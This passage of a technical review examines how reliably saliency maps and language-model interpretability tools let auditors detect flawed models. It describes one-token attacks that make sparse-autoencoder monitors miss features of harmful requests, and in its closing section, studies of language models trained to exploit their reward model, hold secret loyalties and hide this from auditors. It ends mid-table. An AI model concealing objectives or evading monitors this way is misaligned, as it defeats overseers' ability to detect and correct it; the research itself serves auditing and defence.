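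The networks' predictions stayed about as good as before, but the effect on faithfulness was mixed. One measure of faithfulness is the share of features that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked, to flip the prediction, and a lower share is better. R2ET lowered it from 37% to 18% on MNIST but raised it from 24% to 32% on Adult. For the perfectly stable network on Bank, this share rose from 23% with ordinary training to 34%, but removing the top features changed the output more than twice as much, which is an improvement on a second measure.

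R2ET uses no independent information about which features should rank highest. It is designed to preserve the ranking from the previous step when training a model from scratch, and the existing network's ranking when retraining one. Retraining therefore makes the new model more relevant to an audit of the old one. But if the original ranking was misleading, R2ET makes it harder to disturb.

### Robust predictions and robust explanations

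Several earlier studies had concluded that robust classification and robust explanation rise together. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested this by adding another term to adversarial training:

λ × ‖E(f, x + noise) − E(f, x)‖

A positive λ trains the network to have steadier maps under noise, and a negative λ does the opposite. Each image was then attacked to make its map resemble another image's, and an explanation counted as more robust if the two maps remained further apart after the attack.

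On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network classified about 35% of attacked images correctly with either sign of λ, but the remaining distance was 1.27 with a positive λ and 7.59 with a negative one. By Chen, Huang and colleagues' measure, training for steadier maps made explanations less robust. They conclude that explanation robustness can change greatly while classification robustness stays the same.

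That surprising result comes largely from the measure. With a positive λ, the maps of different images were close together before the attack, at a distance of 3.57 compared with 19.00 in the other network. The attack closed 64% of the distance in one network and 60% in the other, so they resisted it about equally well. The measure rightly gives a constant map the worst possible score, but it would give the same score to a network whose gradients were very small.

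The relative figures still support a weaker version of the claim. In the small network, the attack closed 40% of the distance after ordinary training and 59% after adversarial training, even though the ordinarily trained network classified no attacked images correctly. In ResNet18, the attack closed more of the distance after ordinary training (56%) than after adversarial training (32%). An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model with robust predictions also has robust explanations.

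### Auditing a retrained model

All these methods need the developer's cooperation, and retraining produces a different model. In Bhusal and colleagues' ImageNette experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, so the original and retrained networks must have given different answers for at least 25.5% of the test images. A map of the retrained network cannot explain the original's decisions on those images. Even when the answers match, the reasons may differ, as in the switch from neighbourhood to income.

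This problem disappears if the developer deploys the retrained model, because the auditor then examines the model that makes the decisions. A regulator could require such training before release and accept some loss of accuracy for steadier maps. The requirement could also remove some manipulations. In Anders and colleagues' altered loan model, changing each feature by 0.001 can move the output by 1.4, compared with 0.001 in the original model. Adversarial training would penalise the large cancelling weights that hide the role of gender. But this depends on the developer who added those weights carrying out the training honestly.

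A dishonest developer could use the same tools to mislead. R2ET's gap term raises the scores of a list of features above the rest, so a developer who chose the list could push harmless features to the top, much as Heo and colleagues' training moved the highlights to the frame of the picture. An auditor would need to inspect the training code and data, or repeat the training, to rule this out.

None of these experiments measured whether auditors can still use steadier maps to distinguish models that work differently. Training can also remove the difference between the models. If a lender adversarially trained both the income model x₁ and the neighbourhood model 2x₂, each would end up as x₁ with the map (1, 0). Both maps would be stable and correct, but an auditor couldn't tell from them that one of the original models had scored applicants by where they lived.

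## Tests of whether maps reveal a known difference between models

Researchers can test whether maps reveal a difference between models by building two models that differ in a known way. The crudest test compares a trained network with an untrained one. In a more realistic test, researchers plant a flaw in one model, such as reliance on a hospital's tag in an X-ray, and check whether the map shows the flaw or whether a person reading the map notices it.

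### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down until no trained weights remain. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The new network memorises more than 95% of the shuffled labels but does no better than chance on new images. In both tests, a map that reflects what the network has learned should change.

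Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed even when random weights had replaced all the trained ones. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

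Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers, such as the one with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three such layers, a starting signal of (1, 0) becomes (14, 13), and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). These point in almost the same direction, so the map hardly depends on what the layers near the output sent back. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), found the same insensitivity to the upper layers in several related methods, including one version of LRP.

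Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the input. For example, an image might have four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the last two belong to a handwritten digit. With the simpler method of gradient times input, weights of (2, −1, 3, −2) give the map (0, 0, 3, −2), and random weights of (−3, 1, −2, 4) give (0, 0, −2, 4). Both maps highlight the digit, so displaying only the size of each score hides the change. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.78 if we ignore the signs, but −1 if we include them. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages zero, which is close to what Adebayo and colleagues measured.

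Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by removing the multiplication. Integrated Gradients maps of images then looked random once a few layers had random weights. On text, the maps changed greatly when weights were randomized, even with the multiplication, because the method adds up the scores for all the numbers that represent a word, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel.

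How much a map must change to pass is a matter of judgement. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the structural similarity of the maps below 0.99. This threshold is very easy to meet. In Ye and Farnia's experiment, two ResNet50s trained on different pictures had gradient maps with a similarity of only 0.163, so ordinary retraining would pass. A better threshold would be based on how much harmless changes alter the map.

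Random numbers would also pass both tests, so failing is more informative than passing.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may depend on the choice of images. A random network may respond to a handwritten digit simply because the image contains nothing else. The trained network should respond to the digit too, so the two maps could be similar and both correct.

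They therefore designed tasks that a trained network can only solve by using a specific part of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to classify the digit while a second learned to classify the shape. Both were 99% accurate. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label.

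The objection shows that Guided Backpropagation maps do depend on the model in some tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, and the method still fails on ordinary pictures of a single object. An auditor of a medical classifier would need to run the test on medical images. Yona and Greenfeld's digit-and-shape experiment is also closer to an audit than the original test, since both networks are trained and receive the same images but give different answers.

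### Stability scores that miss the change

A standard stability score can be nearly the same for a trained network and a random one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised Inception, an image classifier, in steps, starting from the output. At each step they measured max-sensitivity, which scores stability, and infidelity, which scores faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues had used both scores to test smoothing. The table gives the Integrated Gradients results, averaged over ten images.

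| Layers with random weights | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Last layer | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Last layer and the two groups of blocks before it | 0.38 | 12,700,000 |
| All | 0.32 | 1,360,000 |

Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe max-sensitivity as almost unchanged by randomization. It rose by as much as 57% partway through the randomization, but for the fully random network it was only 10% above its original value. An auditor who looked only at this score would rate the maps from the original and fully random networks as about equally stable.

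Some of the jump in infidelity may come from the size of the outputs. Infidelity is a squared error, so multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 multiplies it by a million. In a language model that classified film reviews, both scores stayed low or fell as the weights became random, although the maps no longer resembled the originals. Both scores are still valid, because they describe how a map relates to the model it came from, and a random network can have a steady and accurate map. Testers have to compare maps from two models to learn whether the maps distinguish them.

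### The same map for a right and a wrong answer

Maps can also stay the same when the model's answer changes. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) used three attacks to make tiny changes to ImageNet photographs so that VGG16 misclassified them. They computed a map for the predicted class of each original and each altered copy. The two maps looked the same with every existing method they tried.

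Input stability covers only changes that leave the prediction the same, so this similarity does not count as stability. Although the map still finds the object, a map that shows the whole bird doesn't help someone investigating why a classifier mistook a vulture for a kite, because it doesn't show what produced the mistake. Its stability score would still be high if the score ignored the predicted label. Gu and Tresp judged the similarity by eye, so their result does not show that the scores were identical.

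When a picture contained objects of two classes, Guided Backpropagation highlighted almost the same pixels for both, yet the average score could differ by as much as 80%. The usual display hides this difference because it rescales every map to the same range of colours.

Gu and Tresp proposed dividing each class's map by its total and then subtracting one class's map from another's. For example, maps of (6, 3, 1) and (3, 6, 1) become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Keeping only the positive differences gives (0.3, 0, 0) for the first class and (0, 0.3, 0) for the second. With this method, the map of the vulture highlighted its head when the attack failed and its wings when the attack succeeded. They assume that the attacker does not know about the method.

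### Planted backgrounds

*Debugging Tests* replaced random networks with ones that had realistic defects. Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

One test compared the maps of 15 methods with two targets. The first target put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to this target, and the other two scored 0.08 or less. The second target weighted the background by the method's own map of the background without an animal, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. High scores are easier to get on this target because it is based partly on the method's own output. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies under noise, had the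 best score on the second target (0.98) and nearly the worst on the first (0.08).

The maps were worse at revealing other defects. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, maps of a mislabelled picture had similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99 with maps from a network trained on the correct label. The results also depended on the similarity measure. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits had a structural similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of almost zero.

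### Suspected and unsuspected cues

The researchers in the background experiment knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know. They added three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) to X-rays of hands and knees and to pictures of dogs. Each cue appeared with only one class, such as X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

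To confirm that a model used the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how many it then assigned to it. They kept a model as flawed if it reassigned more than 85% of these images, and as clean if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

An auditor who suspects the tag would naturally check images that contain it. The table gives the structural similarity between each map of a tagged image and a target that highlights only the tag.

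| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed model | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, flawed model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods correctly highlighted the tag in the flawed models, but they also highlighted it in clean models that ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more in the clean model than in the flawed one. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, scored highest for both the flawed and the clean models, and the same was true for knee X-rays. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs a clean model's map for comparison.

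Smoothing did not reliably help. Compared with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad widened the gap between flawed and clean models for hands and dogs but narrowed it for knees, from 0.09 to 0.01.

An auditor who does not suspect the tag will mostly look at images without it, where no map can highlight it. The maps could then reveal the flaw only by looking odd in some other way. On untagged images, maps from flawed and clean models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods in the table and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unsuspected cue. The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it. By the scale in their own paper, 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. The similarity between two clean models is missing. If it is also about 0.37, the difference between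 the flawed and clean models' maps is not evidence of the flaw.

The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it.

### Differences that a classifier can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first showed how little the earlier measure can reveal, using an invented ideal method that always highlights a planted stripe, or the place where it would be, when the model's reliance on the stripe is relevant. On images without the stripe, this method's maps of flawed and clean models had a similarity of 0.991, while maps made of noise scored 0.996.

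Their own test trains a second network, a judge, to look at a map and decide whether it came from a flawed model. They trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models from different random starting points, used 70 of each to train the judge, and tested it on the other 30 of each. The judge can succeed only if the flaw changes the maps in a way that stands out from the variation caused by retraining. In theory, the lowest loss it can reach is

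1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 if flawed and clean models produce the same range of maps and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. Since real judges fall short of this ideal, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy, where 50% is guessing. The table gives their results for heatmaps of simple shapes.

| Planted cue | All images | Images of the affected class, without the cue | Images of other classes, without the cue |
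|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% | 61% |

So the maps contained evidence of a cue that was absent from the image, often in a form that people could not see. However, a model that relies on a stripe may misclassify shapes without one, so the judge may have detected differences in the models' predictions rather than in their reasoning. The judge also learned from 70 models with exactly this flaw, and an auditor could train such a judge only after guessing what the flaw might be.

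Several newer tests also start from a guess. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) accepts or rejects a stated hypothesis about a cue over a whole dataset, even if people cannot see the cue. Others vary the strength of a planted flaw. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* put a coloured patch on 0% to 100% of the dog pictures in a training set. As the patch became more common, more of the method's top 10% of pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained models with a cue at four rates and found that its scores for real concepts fell along with accuracy on cue-free images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Three versions of a rival method did not track the flaw reliably on both datasets.

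*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to finding an unsuspected flaw, because the auditor does not have to name the cue. For classifiers that take an image and a text together, its method flags a prediction if the balance between the two is unusual for that model. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. At one setting, the method caught 81.0% of the planted text cues and wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary predictions on one dataset and 6.7% on another. It would miss a cue that leaves the balance unchanged, or one that shifts it in most of the reference inputs, since the shifted balance would then look normal.

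### What people make of the maps

People can miss evidence that a map contains. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps therefore seem to have raised some doubt. Most people said that the flawed model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with mislabelled training data or random weights much more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, a clue that an adversarial model would not offer.

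The 2022 study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It warned one group about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
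| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, such as "hospital tag", rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad maps lowered the model's rating from 4 to the neutral 3, with or without a warning. So the maps made people less sure about the model, but knowing what to look for did not help them use the maps to reject it. Similarly, in Yeh and colleagues' experiment with animals and captions, participants did well only with a map that directly compared the two possible answers.

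*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people that included a classifier with a planted bias in telling huskies from wolves. It reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do than if they had seen no explanation.

The way a map is displayed also affects whether people notice bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), 818 non-experts judged biased models from different visualisations. Showing explicit feature values helped them detect bias, though only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Designs that made the bias less noticeable raised trust by a similar amount, although the model was equally biased. A provider can therefore influence the verdict by choosing how to present an accurate map.

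### Training a model to give the right explanation

Explanation-guided training tries to remove a flaw by telling the network which part of the image should matter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes the network's behaviour or only its maps. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They measured what each network relied on by showing it the clothing alone and the cue alone:

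foreground preference = accuracy on the clothing alone − accuracy on the cue alone

Some training methods penalised maps that highlighted anything outside the clothing. These methods raised the share of importance that maps assigned to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the cue no longer matched the label. Another method trained the network on images with everything except the clothing removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and shifted the network's reliance towards the clothing, but improved the maps less. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, since removing the surroundings cannot remove a tint from the clothing.

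The first result shows that a developer can improve a map much more than the behaviour it is supposed to describe, even without the intent to deceive that Heo and colleagues had when they altered their models. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps changed most because the penalty used the gradient. LIME, SHAP and maps made by covering parts of the image changed less, so an auditor should include a method that the developer did not train against.

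Dembinsky and colleagues also found that fidelity cannot be inferred from robustness, by which they mean accuracy after the link between cue and label is removed, not the stability of a map. They measured fidelity by altering features in order of score and checking whether the highest-ranked ones affected the output soonest and most. When the background matched the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made ResNet18 more robust and less reliant on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

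A network that relies on one coloured patch is easy to explain faithfully, because the map only has to highlight the patch. A better network may use many parts of a shirt, which are harder to rank. Fidelity therefore doesn't indicate whether a model is sound or flawed.

### Few benchmarks measure both stability and detection

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and defective models. Such collections now exist, but few if any use the same models to measure both a map's stability and its ability to reveal a planted flaw.

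*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether maps reveal a known difference between models. It pairs synthetic data with models whose behaviour is known in advance, many of them built by hand. The benchmark exposed an error in a popular software library, whose version of DeepLIFT gave importance to features that had no effect.

In one of its tests, networks learn to recognise shapes on either balanced backgrounds or unbalanced backgrounds that reveal the answer. For convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of the attribution inside the shape after balanced training and 53% after unbalanced training. For transformers, the figures were 68% and 49%. The gap was larger for convolutional networks, but their results after unbalanced training had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across five random starts, compared with 2 for transformers.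 An auditor with only one network to examine might therefore judge a transformer more reliably, despite the smaller gap. Some of the variation among the convolutional networks may reflect real differences, if retraining changed how much they used the background.

*XAI-Units* also includes a small language model that gives a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, the method that deletes one word at a time assigned all the importance to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it only 4%. In a less reliable version, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%.

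By default, however, Lee and colleagues use max-sensitivity for only one type of model, whose gradient jumps and for which they give no correct map. They score most of the other models against a known answer but not for stability. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures stability without checking maps against a known answer. Its stability score reaches the maximum of 1 when noise does not change a map, so a constant map would get the maximum score.

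Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, score several properties on the same models, but without a planted flaw. They trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. The most important feature under LIME was the same for nearly every model, while the top SHAP feature differed in 10% to 12% of pairs of models. For each pair that differed, they checked whether each model responded more strongly than the other to its own top SHAP feature. The check failed for 76% of these pairs on house prices and 66% on wine. If each of the two comparisons were a coin toss, 75% would fail, so differences in the top SHAP feature were hardly better than chance at identifying a real difference in behaviour.

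LIME's agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the models may have relied on the same feature or LIME may have obscured the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which, but a test on models with a planted difference would. *XAI-Units* can already compute max-sensitivity for any of its models, so the joint test would need little new software.

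## Evidence from the internals of language models

Input maps that obey implementation invariance are identical for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Auditors therefore have to look at what happens between the input and the output if they worry about what a small edit to a network's weights could do, or suspect that a language model behaves well only during tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, similarly argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that deceives its testers.

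### Features and circuits

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list h as a much longer list z of candidate concepts, or features, most of which are zero for any given text:

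z = φ(W₁h + b₁), with h ≈ W₂z + b₂

The function φ sets weak features to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and b so that h can be rebuilt from z. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder is similar, but its features reproduce what a block of the model computes from h rather than h itself.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a task. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers keep its k connections intact, feed all the others values from an altered prompt, and calculate

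F(k) = (score with k connections intact − score with none intact) ÷ (score of the full model − score with none intact)

Models that perform a task equally well can need circuits of very different sizes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Both completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each needed to reach a given faithfulness.

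| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Which model looks simpler depends on how faithful the circuit must be. The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% faithfulness also appeared with other attack strengths and on a second text collection. But Elimadi trained only one ordinary model on each collection, so the experiment does not show how much circuit size would vary between ordinary models.

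*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Using different altered prompts, or measuring output probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them, can change how the network's components rank in importance. Auditors should therefore fix these choices in advance, as they should the noise level in SmoothGrad.

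### One changed word, different concepts

Because a sparse autoencoder discards weak features, a slight change in the activations can change which concepts it identifies. Suppose it keeps only the stronger of two features, and each feature's strength equals one of two activations. It then identifies the first concept at (1.00, 0.98) and the second at (0.99, 1.00). The activation vector changes by less than 2% of its length, but the two outputs have no concept in common.

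In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could alter which autoencoder features are most active by changing one token of a prompt. They used three openly available models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, and measured the share of the most active features that two prompts had in common. For each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated prompts.

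In Li and colleagues' main experiment, on Gemma2-9B with harmful requests, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original prompt's features to between 20% and 30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated harmless prompt, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with that prompt's features. The attacks also switched more than 60% of the individual features the researchers selected, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. The attacks consistently failed to turn on the features that responded least to a prompt, probably because many of those never respond to anything.

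Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks did this without notably affecting the model's own activations. They base this on simple classifiers that read one broad property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attacks, the classifiers usually missed that property about as often as before, and at most 4.5 percentage points more often. So the model still represented the broad meaning of the prompt. But activations can move a long way in other directions without changing such a classifier's answer, and Li and colleagues don't report the distance between the activations before and after the attacks.

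A one-token edit can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case some features should change, so synonyms are a fairer test. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, but never switched the individual features selected for the test. A monitor that tracks one strongly active feature may therefore keep working under ordinary rewording and still fail against an attacker.

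Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found similar instability in five models. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording, and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The table gives the lowest overlap their attacks produced, averaged over each model's layers.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full paraphrase | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full paraphrase |
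|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means about five did. The largest reductions that Ladner and Althoff quote, 73% and 95%, match the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the least stable of the nine tools. Some of the change also comes from the model. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym, and an accurate account of its internals should reflect that.

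In the leading example, a request about culturing a sample activated features for biology. After an attack, those features no longer activated, so an auditor who relied on them might have approved the request. But the attack searched the range of activations spanned by reworded versions of the request, and the activations it found may not correspond to any sentence a user could type.

Ladner and Althoff cite work showing that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model and data also changes the features it learns. They also cite a finding that automated scores for how well labels fit the features are similar for trained and randomly weighted models. These scores would therefore fail the randomisation test that Guided Backpropagation failed.

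### What a proof about features covers

An autoencoder that always reported the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap of 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require it to match the model. Let 𝓗 be a range of possible activations at one layer. An autoencoder A is δ-equivalent to the model on 𝓗 if

|H − A(H)| ≤ δ in every entry, for all H in 𝓗

For a transcoder, the output of the block it imitates takes the place of H. If 𝓗 is a box, meaning that each activation can vary independently within an interval, the algorithm provably never certifies a δ that is too small. It passes intervals through the network, as Wicker and colleagues do to compute their certificates, and takes a median of 1.4 minutes per input and layer on a laptop.

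The same intervals show which features must stay among the top K. A feature is safe if fewer than K others could reach its lowest possible strength. Suppose K is 2 and the strengths can vary as follows:

| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4.5 |

Features A and B start as the top two. A is certain to stay there because only B can reach 5, but B could drop out because both A and C can reach 4. If s of the top K features are certain to stay, the overlap is at least s ÷ (2K − s), which here is 1 ÷ 3.

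For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff certified a δ below 1. This is a weak result because rewording the input changed the model's activations by similar amounts. Results were worse at later layers, and loose bounds don't fully explain this, because attacks also produced large errors there. Retraining an autoencoder with a penalty on the certified error cut δ by about 90% at layer 6. They could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay there, an overlap of at least 0.05 to 0.08.

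The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each box from the activations of sampled rewordings, and have not proved that it contains the activations of every rewording. A proof about the whole model would require the output of each block to fit inside the next block's box. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6, the box is about five times too small. A small δ also does not show whether the labels are right, or whether the autoencoder has a feature for the danger the auditor is looking for.

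### How much robustness to demand

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies robustness to the removal of parts of the model while the input is held fixed. Its method splits a model's weights into many simple components and finds the few that matter for each input. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, an average of 205 of the about 10,000 components in use mattered at each position in the text.

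Each component c has an importance g between 0 and 1 for a given input. The method multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays in full, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The ideal requirement is that the model's output stays nearly the same for every possible choice of the r values.

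A weaker rule would only require the output to stay the same when all the unimportant components are removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a lookup table could satisfy that rule. A simple example uses the model f(x) = 2x and two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2.

1. Give each input its own component with a weight of 2. Add a third component with a weight of −2, so that the three add up to the model's weight of 2.
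2. For x = 1, call only the first component important. With the others gone, the output is 2, which is correct. For x = 2, the second component alone gives 4, also correct.
3. To explain both inputs together, keep both important components. The weight is now 4, and the outputs are 4 and 8, both wrong.

Each explanation is accurate for its own input, but the two cannot be combined to explain the model. This decomposition fails the stricter rule because restoring the second component when x is 1 doubles the output.

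The stricter rule would also reveal the risk in the loan network x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₂ that an Integrated Gradients map does not show. Removing the last two terms together changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output by 10x₂, so both count as important.

However, requiring robustness to every possible removal is too strict. In Bushnaq and colleagues' toy example, a network has more circuits than neurons. Only a few circuits are active for any input, but each inactive one adds a little noise. Suppose a single active circuit contributes 1 to the output, and 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random.

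1. The noise mostly cancels. Its typical total is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the output is close to 1.
2. An adversary removes every circuit whose noise is negative. About 5,000 positive contributions remain, and they add up to 5.
3. The output is now about 6. The strict rule would conclude that the inactive circuits matter, although the network hardly uses them, and the short explanation in terms of one active circuit would fail.

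Bushnaq and colleagues compromise by making the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. The signs of the noise differ between inputs, so the 5,000 circuits whose noise has the same sign on one input would typically add only about 0.07 on another. A lookup table would still fail, because its faults affect many inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition is only moderately robust by this test. The KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original and reduced models, which is zero when the two agree, was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its choice of removals, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking which components someone would realistically remove, and for which inputs. That standard suits an engineer who edits a model in good faith. An auditor who distrusts the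 developer would also have to consider edits chosen to exploit the cases it leaves out.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

The most direct test of these tools is whether they help someone find a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders among the tools of such audits. The experiment cannot isolate what the autoencoder contributed, because only one team failed and several tools were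 used together.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour (example conversations or documents that described it) and two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table gives selected results.

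| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
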